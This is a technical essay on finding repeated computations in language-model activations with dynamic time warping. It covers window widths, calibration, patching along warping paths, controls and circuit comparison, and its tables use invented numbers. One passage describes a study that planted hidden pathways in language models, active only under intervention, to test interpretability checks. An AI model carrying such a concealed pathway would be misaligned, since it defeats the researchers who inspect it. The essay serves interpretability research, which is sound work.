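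Even this may be slow. Alaee et al. report that SWAMP took about nine hours on a million values, not the eight minutes given in the expanded paper. At that speed, 99 null searches would take about 37 days for one layer and one length, so a first study would have to use much shorter sequences.

A more efficient test is to find a motif in one set of prompts, fix the segment, the window and the largest acceptable distance, and then search for further occurrences in a held-out set. This takes 100,000 comparisons instead of five billion, which lowers the expected number of chance matches in the artificial case with ten states from seven to about 0.00015. The held-out prompts should use different names and phrasing, because otherwise a motif that reflects shared words would also pass.

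The path can also overfit. *A General Optimization Framework for Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) detects this by testing the warp on data points left out of the fit. With activations, a researcher could find the path from half of the principal components and measure the distance along that path in the other half. If the alignment is real, the distance should also be small there. This test is limited because both halves come from the same tokens, so repeated words would affect both.

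### Changing the cost function

Another approach is to change DTW so that fewer false merges get a small distance. *Amercing* (2021) adds a fixed penalty *ω* to every step that isn't diagonal:

$$\gamma(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\{\gamma(i-1,j-1),\ \gamma(i-1,j)+\omega,\ \gamma(i,j-1)+\omega\}.$$

A path between segments of *n* and *m* tokens has at least |*n* − *m*| non-diagonal steps, each with a penalty of *ω*, so the distance is at least |*n* − *m*|*ω*. The penalty never reduces the distance, so existing lower bounds remain valid and an exact search can still use them.

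The solar wind study lists other remedies, including a weight that pushes the path towards the diagonal. The weight usually multiplies the running totals of the two non-diagonal neighbours. This has no effect on the repeats in *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, *c*, because all the totals are zero. Another remedy is Sakoe and Chiba's slope limit with *P* = 1, which requires a diagonal step after every step along an axis.

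Derivative DTW compares the changes between neighbouring positions instead of the values, which produces fewer many-to-one matches, according to *Feature preserving data assimilation via feature alignment* (2025). The table shows these remedies applied to sequences that begin with 0, end with 5 and have one, two or three 2s in between.

| Method | One repeat against three | Two repeats against three |
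|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DTW | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplying weight | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed penalty *ω* | 2*ω* | *ω* |
| A diagonal step after each side step | 4 | 0 |
| Differences between neighbours | 8 | 0 |

Only the fixed penalty distinguishes two repeats from three. Taking differences fails because the changes are 2, 0, 3 in one sequence and 2, 0, 0, 3 in the other, and warping removes the extra zero just as it removed the extra 2. Taking differences also discards the level, so 0, 2, 5 would match 10, 12, 15 exactly. With activations, losing the level would remove most of the information about which state the model is in.

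The fixed penalty also lowers the ranking of the slow repetitions that the search is meant to find, because it adds the same amount whether the extra tokens are additional attempts, additional words or pieces of a surname. Scaling both segments to the same length first would limit the penalty to local differences in speed, but it would also hide part of the difference in the number of repeats.

Gong and Chen instead add context by passing each sequence through a fixed recurrent network, so that each state also reflects earlier inputs, and then running DTW on the states. In nearest-neighbour classification, this beat ordinary DTW on 74 of 85 datasets, and it distinguished the two hand movements that DTW had aligned. Transformer activations already include earlier context, so the same step would probably add less. It may not recover long counts either, because a recurrent network whose memory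 fades tends to settle into a steady state when its input keeps repeating.

The simplest option is to keep the distance unchanged and report duration beside it. For each match, a researcher can give the number of tokens in both segments and the longest run that the path pairs with a single position. This doesn't remove any matches, and it makes *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, *c* easy to tell apart from *a*, *b*, *c*. Jain's results suggest that separating duration from distance loses little accuracy. He ran DTW on condensed forms, which discard duration, and nearest-neighbour classification was practically as accurate as with ordinary DTW. To do the same with activations, a researcher would have to choose how close two neighbouring vectors must be to count as a repeat, then record how many vectors each run contained.

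## How wide should the warping window be for token sequences?

A wide warping window lets DTW match occurrences with very different timing, but it can also make unrelated segments look similar. Narrowing the window prevents many of these false matches but misses some of the slow repetitions the search is supposed to find.

Many data mining studies set the window to 10% of the series length. Ratanamahatana and Keogh, in *Everything you know about Dynamic Time Warping is Wrong*, trace this habit to speech recognition and see no reason for it beyond historical inertia. They tested every width from 0% to 100% on seven datasets, classifying each series by its nearest neighbour. Accuracy peaked at a width of 1% on one dataset, 3% on four, 8% on one and 10% on one. They also tried and failed to create a large artificial dataset that needed a width above 10%.

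These percentages are hard to apply to tokens. Three percent of a 20-token segment is 0.6 tokens, which rounds to either no warping or a one-token window, which is 5%. In a ten-token phrase, a one-token window is 10%. The realistic choices for short segments are therefore 0, 1, 2 or 3 tokens. Alaee and colleagues give widths as absolute numbers, partly because different ways of rounding a percentage may change the results. They have also seen people read the width as the total for both sides of the diagonal, which halves the intended window. A study of activations should give its window in tokens and say that it applies to each side.

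### What the best width depends on

Dau, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing dynamic time warping’s window width for time series data mining applications*, argue that no single width suits all data of a given type. They built artificial series of 500 random values, each with a raised plateau of 5 to 20 values. The plateau was in the first half of the series in one class and near the end in the other. When they clustered ten of these series without warping, the classes were mixed, presumably because two short plateaus from the same class rarely overlap. A window of 10% separated the classes perfectly. Unlimited warping mixed them again, because an early plateau in one series can then match a late plateau in another.

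The best width also depends on how long the plateaus in a series last, not only on how much their timing varies. Dau and colleagues added the same amount of random warping to two datasets that differed only in plateau width. Clustering with a distance measure that allowed no warping failed on the narrow plateaus but hardly changed on the broad ones, which still overlapped after the shift. Activations may behave similarly. A state that lasts one token has to line up exactly, while one that lasts six tokens still overlaps after a shift of two. If so, the best window could differ between layers of the same model, even on the same text.

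The best window also depends on the task. Dau and colleagues measured clustering with the Rand index, the share of pairs that a clustering correctly puts together or keeps apart. On a dataset of Swedish leaves, the index fell from 0.87 without warping to 0.32 with a window of 10%, although some warping slightly improved classification on the same data. They explain that nearest-neighbour classification depends only on the closest series, whereas clustering depends on distances within whole groups. In motif search, finding a motif pair depends on the closest neighbour, while building a motif set depends on the distances among all its members, so a window that finds good pairs may be too wide for building sets.

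### Do more comparisons call for a narrower window?

The best width also depends on the amount of data. When Ratanamahatana and Keogh repeatedly halved the number of series in their datasets, accuracy peaked at wider windows. Dau and colleagues found the same pattern in their plateau data. With only 32 series, the best window averaged 46% of the series length over 100 runs, and larger datasets tended to need much narrower windows.

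Alaee and colleagues discuss whether motif search, which compares every pair of segments, might need a width close to zero if the best width shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. There would then be no reason to warp.

This argument combines two effects of using a larger classification dataset. Every class has more members, so each series is more likely to have a correct neighbour with nearly the same timing. There are also more series from the wrong classes that might match closely by accident. In motif search, only the number of wrong candidates is certain to grow. If a model performs a lookup twice, once over five tokens and once over nine, adding a million tokens of unrelated text doesn't create a better-timed match for either occurrence. There is still a good case for a narrow window, but the case for allowing no warping is weaker than the classification results suggest.

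Alaee and colleagues answer the argument with examples. In 34 minutes of recordings from a sap-sucking insect, the best Euclidean pair of 100-second segments was only vaguely similar, while the best DTW pair showed a closely repeated feeding pattern. In recordings from another insect, Euclidean distance failed to match two occurrences of a four-second probing behaviour because peaks in one lined up with valleys in the other. In the earlier household electricity test, which involved 184 million pairs, allowing warping of up to 16 values out of 400 (4%) still worked better than allowing none.

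A very small window can be enough. Alaee and colleagues took a motif of a person drinking while standing from a wrist sensor recording and used it to search a second recording with 20 such drinks. DTW found 17 of them, and Euclidean distance found nine. Their window was 4 values for a segment of 300, or 1.3%. But the final step was a search with a single query, so it doesn't test the argument about pairs.

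The examples show that the best width for motif search isn't always zero. Alaee and colleagues used one width per dataset, so the examples don't show how the best width changes with the amount of data. Even in the eye-writing experiment, they kept the window at 24 values as the sentences grew from 8 to 64 words. A direct test would vary both the width and the amount of data.

Alaee and colleagues also say that data with an external rhythm rarely benefit from warping. Two weeks of pedestrian traffic outside a Melbourne train station lined up almost perfectly without it, because the working day sets the timing. Aligning seven breaths in one recording with seven in another, however, required very uneven warping. Prompts made from a template resemble the pedestrian traffic. If only a name changes and every name is a single token, each step falls at the same position in every prompt, and a window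 of zero is probably best. Freely written text is more like the breathing data, because the same step can fall at different positions.

### How a steady tempo difference uses up the window

Suppose that one occurrence takes *r* times as many tokens as another throughout. After *k* tokens of the faster occurrence, the slower one has taken *rk*, so the correct path is

$$\text{drift} = k\,|r-1|$$

positions off the diagonal. A window of *w* tokens therefore lasts for *w*/|*r* − 1| tokens. With a window of 4 and a tempo ratio of 1.25, it lasts for 16 tokens of the faster occurrence, or 20 of the slower. After that, the correct path lies outside the band, and DTW has to pair each state with the wrong one.

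| Tempo ratio | Window of 1 | Window of 2 | Window of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
| 1.25 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A window defined as a percentage of segment length still limits the tempo ratio, because drift also grows in proportion to the segment. At any length, a 10% window can handle a steady tempo ratio *r* of at most about 1.1, and a 3% window about 1.03. None of the best widths in Ratanamahatana and Keogh's tests could handle a ratio of 1.25. Their classification results are consistent with this, because they stretched all series in a dataset to the same length before varying the window.

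Rescaling both segments to the same length first, as in scaled and warped matching, removes this steady drift. Ratanamahatana and Keogh tested whether rescaling reduces accuracy. On four datasets with series of different lengths, they compared DTW on the original series with DTW on series stretched to the length of the longest. They gave the original series an advantage by using whichever of four ways to normalize the distance worked best. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and they couldn't construct an artificial problem in which it was.

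This supports rescaling first, with some reservations. Ratanamahatana and Keogh report accuracy over whole datasets, not at particular tempo ratios, so we can't tell how well rescaling would work at a ratio of 1.8. Each of their series was also a complete example, whereas in a motif search we don't know where an occurrence ends and have to try several lengths.

Rescaling helps much less if all the extra tokens come at one point. Take a phrase of *N* words with one token each, and a second phrase in which word number *p* is a rare name with *e* extra tokens. Without rescaling, the window must be at least *e*. If we stretch the first phrase to the length of the second, the largest offset becomes

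$$e \cdot \max\left(\frac{p-1}{N},\ \frac{N-p}{N}\right),$$

because the stretching spreads the extra tokens over the whole phrase and the correct path doesn't. For an eight-word phrase with a name split into four pieces, *e* is 3. If the name is the fourth word, the largest offset is 1.5, so the window can shrink from 3 to 2. If the name comes first, the offset is about 2.6 and the window has to stay at 3. Keeping only the last piece of each word, as in the earlier comparison of ways to remove the tokenizer's effect, solves this problem better than either rescaling or a wider window.

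### Bands, slope limits and penalties

Rescaling can't help when one occurrence is slower than the other in its first half and faster in its second. Suppose both take 40 tokens, but the first step takes 20 tokens in one and 25 in the other, which leaves 20 and 15 tokens for the second step. The lengths are equal, so rescaling changes nothing, and the correct path still drifts 5 positions from the diagonal. At five times the length, it drifts 25 positions. A band would therefore have to widen as segments get longer, which would admit more false matches.

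A slope limit suits this case better because it restricts how fast the path may drift rather than how far. Sakoe and Chiba's limit of one diagonal step after each side step permits any tempo ratio between ½ and 2, over any length. But it rules out sudden delays. A name split into four pieces needs three side steps in a row, which this limit forbids and a band of 3 allows. A slope limit seems better for long segments in which the tempo changes gradually, such as passages of written reasoning, and a band seems better for short phrases that contain a split word.

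The Itakura parallelogram is a slope limit measured from the two corners. For two segments of 40 tokens, it allows an offset of about 10 tokens in the middle, which is enough for the drift of 5, but almost none at the ends. Data mining researchers generally consider it inferior to the band, and Alaee and colleagues quote a comparison on 85 datasets that supports this. They show a likely reason with a few noisy waves. When they shifted one wave slightly, it became the outlier in a clustering with the parallelogram, while a clustering with the band hardly changed.

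They argue that this weakness matters less in motif search, because the search tries every starting position and will find the one where the two ends line up. When they repeated three of their searches with the parallelogram, they found essentially the same motifs, and the searches were 80% faster on the electricity and insect data and 9% faster on the gyroscope data. The parallelogram gives a tighter lower bound, and most of that bound comes from the two ends, so adding up the ends first lets the search abandon bad candidates sooner.

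Three datasets is a small sample, and in several of the motifs that Alaee and colleagues examined, the timing differences were concentrated in the middle, where the parallelogram allows the most warping. The argument about starting positions does apply to tokens in the common case where a segment opens with a name split into several tokens, because the search can start the segment at the name's last piece. It can't do this when the split name is the second word. The parallelogram is therefore worth trying on long segments, but for phrases of five or ten tokens it allows too little warping near the ends.

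A third option is to penalize warping instead of forbidding it. Herrmann and Webb's *Amercing* adds a fixed penalty *ω* to every step off the diagonal and sets no limit on drift. At a tempo ratio of 1.25, a 40-token occurrence incurs a penalty of 10*ω*, whereas a window of 4 excludes the correct path. If the segments have equal lengths, a path that leaves the diagonal must also return to it, so its penalty is at least 2*ω*. The best path therefore leaves the diagonal only if this reduces the summed distance between matched tokens by more than the penalty.

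The penalty also allows finer control on short segments. A window for two ten-token segments has only ten settings, from 0 to 9, and the useful ones are probably 0, 1 and 2. The penalty can take any value from zero, which gives ordinary DTW, to one so large that the path never leaves the diagonal. But *ω* is in the same units as the distance between two activations, and these distances differ between layers and models, so it would make sense to set *ω* as a fraction of the median distance at the chosen layer. Whether this works better than a narrow band on activations is untested.

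### Widths in studies of language models

Published work on language models gives little guidance. Hsu and colleagues used DTW to align a model's hidden states for spoken and written versions of a question, and compared a band of width 64 with no band. They tested 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, at four layers and with two distance measures. The band did not change either of their statistics in any setting.

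But both statistics describe layers. One measures how close the best-matching text layers come to a straight line as the speech layer increases, and the other counts how often two neighbouring speech layers match the same text layer. Neither measures which tokens the path aligned, so the band could have changed the path without noticeably changing either statistic. A band of 64 may also have been too wide to exclude much. And because the pairs were known in advance, a narrower band had no false matches to prevent.

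Garcés Arias aligned per-token measurements of coherence and diversity without a warping window. The texts varied substantially in length, so a narrow band on the original curves would have left some pairs with no alignment path. Unlimited warping is riskier on activations than on these slowly changing curves because it has more opportunities to find an accidental match. DTW had no advantage over the final value of the curve in this study, but that result doesn't show how a narrower window would have performed.

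### Choosing a width from known pairs

The evidence suggests measuring the best width on the data at hand. Dau and colleagues developed a way to do this for clustering with very few labels. They cluster the data at every width, then show a person pairs of series and ask whether the two belong together. They skip pairs that are grouped the same way at every width, since those can't help to choose between widths. They then pick the width whose clustering matches the most answers, choosing the smaller width if there is a tie. As few as 16 answers could greatly improve the clustering.

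A person can compare two curves by eye but can't look at two sequences of 4,096-dimensional vectors and decide whether the computations match. The labels have to come from the way the prompts were built. A possible procedure for motif search is:

1. Build known matches, in which two prompts require the same step but use different names and wording. They should cover the tempo ratios that the search is meant to find. Retokenized copies of a text can provide more.
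2. Build known non-matches. Some should be deliberately hard, such as the same phrase in a different role or the same two steps in the opposite order. The rest can be random pairs from unrelated tasks.
3. Set aside held-out prompts with other names and templates before computing any distances.
4. For each width, rescale each pair to equal length and compute its warped distance. Set a cutoff that only a fixed share of the non-matches fall below.
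5. Count how many known matches fall below the cutoff, and choose the smallest width that comes close to the best count.
6. Apply this width and cutoff, without changes, to the held-out prompts.

Each width needs its own distance cutoff because widening the window can only lower distances, for matches and non-matches alike. With one cutoff for all widths, the widest window would always produce the most matches.

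The next table uses invented numbers for 100 known matches of 20 tokens each. It shows how many of these matches fall below the cutoff when the cutoff admits 1 in 100 non-matches, and when it admits 1 in a million.

| Window (tokens) | Matches found, 1 in 100 non-matches admitted | Matches found, 1 in a million admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 30 |
| 1 | 74 | 41 |
| 2 | 83 | 38 |
| 3 | 84 | 32 |
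| 5 | 71 | 14 |
| No limit | 49 | 3 |

With the looser cutoff, windows of 2 and 3 do best, but they differ by only one match, so we would choose 2. With the stricter cutoff, we would choose 1. In this invented example, the best width shrinks as the cutoff gets stricter, as we would expect from the argument about multiplying comparisons.

The stricter column is the relevant one for a large search. Among five billion pairs, a cutoff that admits 1 in 100 non-matches would return about 50 million false matches, and one that admits 1 in a million would still return about 5,000. Ratanamahatana and Keogh advise choosing the width on a dataset of realistic size instead of generalizing from toy problems. Estimating a rate of one in a million takes several million non-matches, but these are easy to produce. Comparing 3,000 segments from arithmetic prompts with 3,000 from family stories gives nine million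 pairs, of which nine should fall below the cutoff. Some pairs may share a minor step, such as assembling a split word, so a researcher should inspect the closest ones before calling them false.

Now suppose that we apply the window of 1 and its strict cutoff to held-out prompts, and 36 of 100 new matches and 31 of nine million new non-matches fall below the cutoff. The 36 matches are fairly close to the original 41, but the 31 non-matches are more than three times the expected nine. At that rate, a search of five billion pairs would return about 17,000 false matches. The original non-matches were probably too uniform, so we should collect more varied ones and repeat the calibration. We would then need a new held-out set, because the old one could no longer serve as an independent test if we used it to adjust the cutoff.

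Choosing the window also requires many known matches. Dau and colleagues used a dataset of people either drawing a gun or only pointing, and found that choosing the window with the small training set led to no warping, although a window of 2% would have cut misclassifications by 6%.

Even after a successful calibration, a strict cutoff misses many true matches, 59 of 100 in the example. A researcher can recover some of them by searching twice. The first search uses a narrow window to find one pair among billions. The second uses one member of that pair as a query to look for the rest. Because the second search makes far fewer comparisons, it can use a looser cutoff and a wider window, calibrated separately on the same known pairs.

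## How can one test whether matched segments use the same mechanism?

A calibrated search can find pairs of segments that are closer than chance would explain, but only an intervention can show that they share a mechanism. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, is a natural choice. When the runs have different lengths, a warping path can determine where to put the copy. The procedure below is a proposal that combines these two established methods.

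### Patching along a warping path

Take two prompts, and suppose that every word is one token:

- "Petra is in a country whose currency is the", which the model completes with "dinar".
- "The ruins of Machu Picchu are in a country whose capital is", which the model completes with "Lima".

A search has matched the parts that end in "country", which have five tokens and nine. The warping path pairs "Petra" with all five tokens of "The ruins of Machu Picchu", then pairs the other four words one to one. If the model performs the same lookup in both segments, each should contain a variable, the country, with the value Jordan in one prompt and Peru in the other. The test has four steps:

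1. Run both prompts, confirm that the model completes them correctly, and choose a layer.
2. Write down the prediction. If the activation at "Petra" replaces the one at "Picchu", the answer should change from "Lima" to "Amman", the capital of Jordan.
3. Make the replacement and let the model finish the run.
4. Record whether the model gave the predicted answer, its original answer or something else.

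The prompts ask different final questions so that "Amman" is the answer to neither. If the patch only carried over the other prompt's answer, the result would be "dinar". Writing down the prediction before running the patch also matters, because a patch can change the output in many ways, and it is easy to find a reason for a change after seeing it.

A successful patch in this direction shows that the Machu Picchu run can use what the activation at "Petra" contains. It doesn't show that the Petra run uses that information, since the activation at a famous name probably holds many facts that aren't needed to complete the prompt. The researcher should also patch in the other direction, from "Picchu" to "Petra", and predict that "dinar" changes to "sol".

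### When several tokens match one

The path pairs "Petra" with five positions, so the researcher has to choose among them. The last is the best default because only the activation at "Picchu" can reflect the whole name, just as the last piece of a split word reflects the whole word. In the other direction, five activations are candidates for one position, and the last is again the best choice. Averaging them would give a vector that the model never produced.

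Patching only "Picchu" leaves "Machu" in place, and later tokens can still get Peru from it, so the patch might fail even though the mechanism is shared. Copying the activation at "Petra" into all five positions would remove Peru, but the resulting run of five identical landmarks could itself affect the answer. A less disruptive option is to replace the activation at "Machu" with the one at the same position in a neutral phrase of the same length, such as "The ruins of some place". The activations at "The ruins of" are already identical in the two phrases, because the text up to that point is the same.

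Any rule for choosing the patch position has to be fixed in advance, because trying all five positions and reporting the best one gives the patch five chances to succeed.

### Position encoding

A patch along a warping path usually moves an activation to a different position, which can change the result for reasons unrelated to the country. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so a patched activation still contains information about its old position. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position. The residual stream is not rotated, so an activation patched there gets the angle of its new position. Patching attention's stored keys would carry over the old angle.

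Activations can also reflect position indirectly. For example, the number of repeated words could be recovered from them with Venkatesh's probes. As a simple precaution, one can add four neutral tokens before "Petra" so that the two names have the same position in their prompts. This also keeps "Petra" from being the first token, where massive activations are likely.

### Unnatural activations

Patching may also put the model in a state that no ordinary text would cause. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that this eventually happens when researchers swap single coordinates between activations. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking one coordinate from (0.9, 0) and the other from (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which has length 1.27 and lies outside the disc. Copying a whole activation avoids this problem, but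 the activations around the copied vector still come from a different sentence.

An intervention that puts a model in an unnatural state may activate a pathway that the model never uses on real text. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) planted such pathways in four language models to test how often this misleads researchers. Each pathway was inactive on every benchmark prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the network out of its normal range. Switching the pathway off afterwards showed which successful interventions had depended on it.

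Checking whether the patched activation looks normal did little to identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. For choosing between "he" and "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation identified these cases with scores of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations. This casts doubt on the check in the software library *reward-lens* (2026), which flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a vector lies from the average relative to the normal variation in each direction. Liu and Chen found that this distance scored 0.82 in one setting and 0.32 in another.

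After the patch, their own test forces later neurons back into the range they have in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. Scores were 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

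The risk was greatest for methods that optimise the intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction of an activation to swap. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on planted pathways when these were present during training and visible in individual neurons. Patching along a warping path doesn't learn a direction, so it should be safer, although trying many layers and positions is also a mild form of optimisation. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, but the test couldn't have reliably detected unusual combinations.

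### Controls

A successful patch is hard to interpret without knowing how often other patches succeed. Several comparisons are useful:

- **A random position.** Put the activation at "Petra" somewhere else in the nine-token segment. If the answer still changes to "Amman", the exact position doesn't matter.
- **Linear rescaling.** Stretching five positions evenly over nine pairs "Petra" with "The", and "Picchu" with "in". If this works as well as the warping path, the path adds nothing.
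- **An equally close segment from a different task.** "Jordan is a small country" names the country outright, so the model has nothing to look up. The researcher selects such segments so that their warped distances are the same as those of the real matches.
- **Retokenized text.** Use one template for both prompts, change only the landmark, and retokenize one of them. A failure then points to the path or to the unusual split.
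- **Equal lengths.** Patch from "The ruins of ancient Petra are in a country", where every position already lines up. If even this fails, the country is probably not at that position in that layer, and a failure along the warping path would mean nothing.

The following counts are invented. They cover 200 pairs of prompts for which warping and rescaling choose different positions.

| Patch | Predicted answer | Original answer | Other answer |
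|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths | 176 | 15 | 9 |
| Retokenized text | 161 | 24 | 15 |
| Warping path | 138 | 43 | 19 |
| Linear rescaling | 34 | 149 | 17 |
| Random other position | 12 | 171 | 17 |
| Equally close, country named outright | 129 | 47 | 24 |

The warping path produces the predicted answer for 69% of the pairs, compared with 17% for rescaling and 6% for a random position. In this example, the path therefore finds corresponding positions that the simpler methods do not find. The upper limit is about 88%, the rate at which the patch works when the lengths are equal.

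In the bottom row, patches from segments that name the country succeed for 64.5% of the pairs, and the difference of 4.5 percentage points is within the range of chance for samples of this size. In the Machu Picchu run, the model can evidently use an activation that stands for Jordan whether or not it had to look Jordan up. A pass therefore shows that the two segments contain interchangeable information at that layer and that later computation uses it in the predicted way. It doesn't show whether the model obtained the information by the same steps, or how many repeated steps the path merged into one.

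The layer also matters, because in an early layer the activation at "Petra" may identify only the landmark, and the Machu Picchu run may then do the lookup itself. That would be evidence of a shared later step. To test the lookup directly, the researcher has to identify the components that perform it and compare them between the two segments.

### Comparing components across different lengths

Researchers often find these components with edge attribution patching, where an edge is a connection from one component to another. They run a prompt and an altered version of it, and estimate the effect of changing each edge as

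$$g(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M,$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of component *u* in the two runs, and $\nabla_v M$ is how sensitive the measured answer *M* is to the input of component *v*. The edges with the largest effects form the circuit. The subtraction happens position by position, so, as the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) explains, both prompts must have the same number of tokens. Each occurrence of a computation can have its own altered prompt of equal length, but the resulting scores for five positions and nine still don't line up.

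Many automatic methods avoid this problem by summing each edge's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under this approach, an edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can total near zero, while an edge with small effects everywhere can outrank one that is crucial at a single position. In GPT-2 small, the top 1% of edges changed by 17.1% depending on whether positive and negative scores could cancel, compared with 3.9% between different samples of the data.

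A schema divides every prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both belong to the span "subject", and the circuit treats each as a single position. The method scores edges on the actual tokens, adds up the scores within each span, and averages over prompts. On a task about completing years, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than position-blind ones and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people when the language model was also given the tokens that mattered most.

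All prompts must contain the same spans in the same order. A warping path has the same requirement, so it could supply the spans for two matched segments. For example, "Petra" and "The ruins of Machu Picchu" would form one span, and each later word would be its own span. This use is a conjecture, and scores can still cancel inside a span. A longer span also adds up more terms, so a slow occurrence may appear to rely more on an edge only because it has more tokens.

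Once each segment has a circuit, the simplest comparison is their overlap, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits with 40 and 50 edges that share 30 have an overlap of 30/60, or 0.5. Interpreting that number requires a lower reference point, the overlap with a circuit for an unrelated task, and an upper one, the overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data. If those are 0.45 and 0.55, an overlap of 0.5 is weak evidence for or against a shared mechanism.

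A stronger test is to find the circuit on the fast prompts, disable everything outside it on the slow prompts, and check whether the model still answers correctly. The researcher should also check whether the model fails when the circuit itself is disabled, and whether it fails when a circuit from an unrelated task is disabled instead. The last control matters because *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that disabling one task's attention heads and MLP blocks also hurt performance on other tasks.

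### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

We can ask which components a model reuses in general, instead of starting from matched segments. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran ten million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they found the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then divided the network into communities of up to 128 neurons.

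Three interventions tested the communities on another ten million prompts. Removing the community had to change the prediction substantially. Removing all other MLP neurons in the same layers, except a few that are almost always active, had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged. Removing both the community and those other neurons had to change the prediction, since otherwise the layers might not matter for that prompt.

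One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. These six neurons, plus four of the always-active ones, could replace all 86,016 MLP neurons in their layers with little change in most predictions. Removing any one of the six had little effect because the others compensated. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time could therefore conclude that none was involved.

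Communities of neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of the held-out prompts, and of at least twelve layers for 3.3%. In a smaller comparison, shuffling neurons between communities lowered coverage from 9.9% to 2.9%, so the groupings contain information, but they only partly explain a minority of prompts. Of the communities that Shilov and colleagues classified, only 3.7% involved retrieval or computation, while 42.3% completed common phrases.

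The method examines only the last token of a prompt, so it can compare segments of different lengths. A researcher could cut each prompt off at the end of its matched segment and check whether the same community passes all three tests in both. Passing would be good evidence of a shared component, but failing would be only weak evidence against one, because the method misses computations spread over several positions, which are the ones a warped search looks for.

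### Similar meaning with different attributions

It would be convenient if segments with the same meaning always used the same components, but Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, found otherwise. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3 8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They then described each answer in two ways: by its meaning, and by an attribution signature, which lists how much each internal feature of the question contributed to the answer. For feature *j* and an answer of *T* tokens, the signature is

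$$a[j] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_j\,\frac{\partial \tilde\ell_t}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the feature's activation and $\tilde\ell_t$ is the score of the answer's token *t* relative to the average word in the vocabulary. Dividing by *T* makes answers of different lengths comparable.

Signatures often differed between answers with similar meanings, and were sometimes similar when the meanings differed. For a question about who sang a certain song, the broadest groups reflected style rather than content. One group contained formatted sentences that named a solo artist, and another contained answers that named a band and then listed its members. The artists varied widely within each group.

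Cho and colleagues tested the groups by strengthening or weakening the five or ten most important features of a typical member. The strength of this change correlated with the model's preference for answers in the group at 0.20 to 0.39, compared with close to zero for groups based only on meaning. The signatures therefore capture something causal, though the effect is modest.

"Different mechanisms" is a strong description of these results, because the signatures are linear estimates that cover only MLP features. Each signature is also calculated for the words of its answer, so the signatures of two paraphrases could differ even if most of the computation were the same. For motif search, the results mainly suggest that similar meaning is not enough to label two segments as a known match, for example in a calibration set of paraphrases.

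Researchers could also use attribution signatures to check matched segments quickly, but each feature is tied to a position in the question, so they would have to combine positions into spans before comparing two prompts. They would also have to check the order of steps separately, because averaging over *T* discards it, as averaging activations does.

### A hard case: adding on a clock

A test of shared mechanism is most convincing if it gives the right result where we already know the answer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides a possible test case. It studies small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so three hours after 10 is 1. The networks used 59 numbers instead of a clock's 12.

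The networks usually place the numbers on a circle, a pattern that many studies of modular addition report, according to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026). Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to continue from there. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out the sum from the direction of their midpoint. With *p* numbers and *w* = 2π*k*/*p* for some whole number *k*, the scores for a possible answer *c* are

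$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor appears because the midpoint of two distant points lies near the centre of the circle, where its direction is harder to read. With 12 numbers and *k* = 1, the scores for the correct answer 7 are:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.97 |
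| 2 + 5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 + 6 | 1 | 0.26 |

Numbers on exactly opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7, have a Pizza score of 0 for every answer. Trained networks avoid errors by using several circles and reach 100% accuracy with either algorithm.

Patching an input would not distinguish the Pizza network from the Clock network. If we replace the 4 in 3 + 4 with a 6, both should change their answer from 7 to 9. They share variables, have similar embeddings and give the same answers, but the steps in between differ. Detecting this requires a measurement that gives different results for the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the correct answer's score varied for reasons other than the gap between the inputs. This was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network and 0.85 for a typical Clock network. They also compared how the score responds to small changes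 in each input. The responses were almost identical in the Pizza network (99% similarity) but not in the Clock network (33%).

For matched segments in a language model, the equivalent test would be to record the size of the change a patch causes, as well as the answer. If the model's confidence depends on the inputs differently in the two segments, they may reach the same variable by different steps. This test requires specific hypotheses about the possible steps, which we don't have for most language model behaviour.

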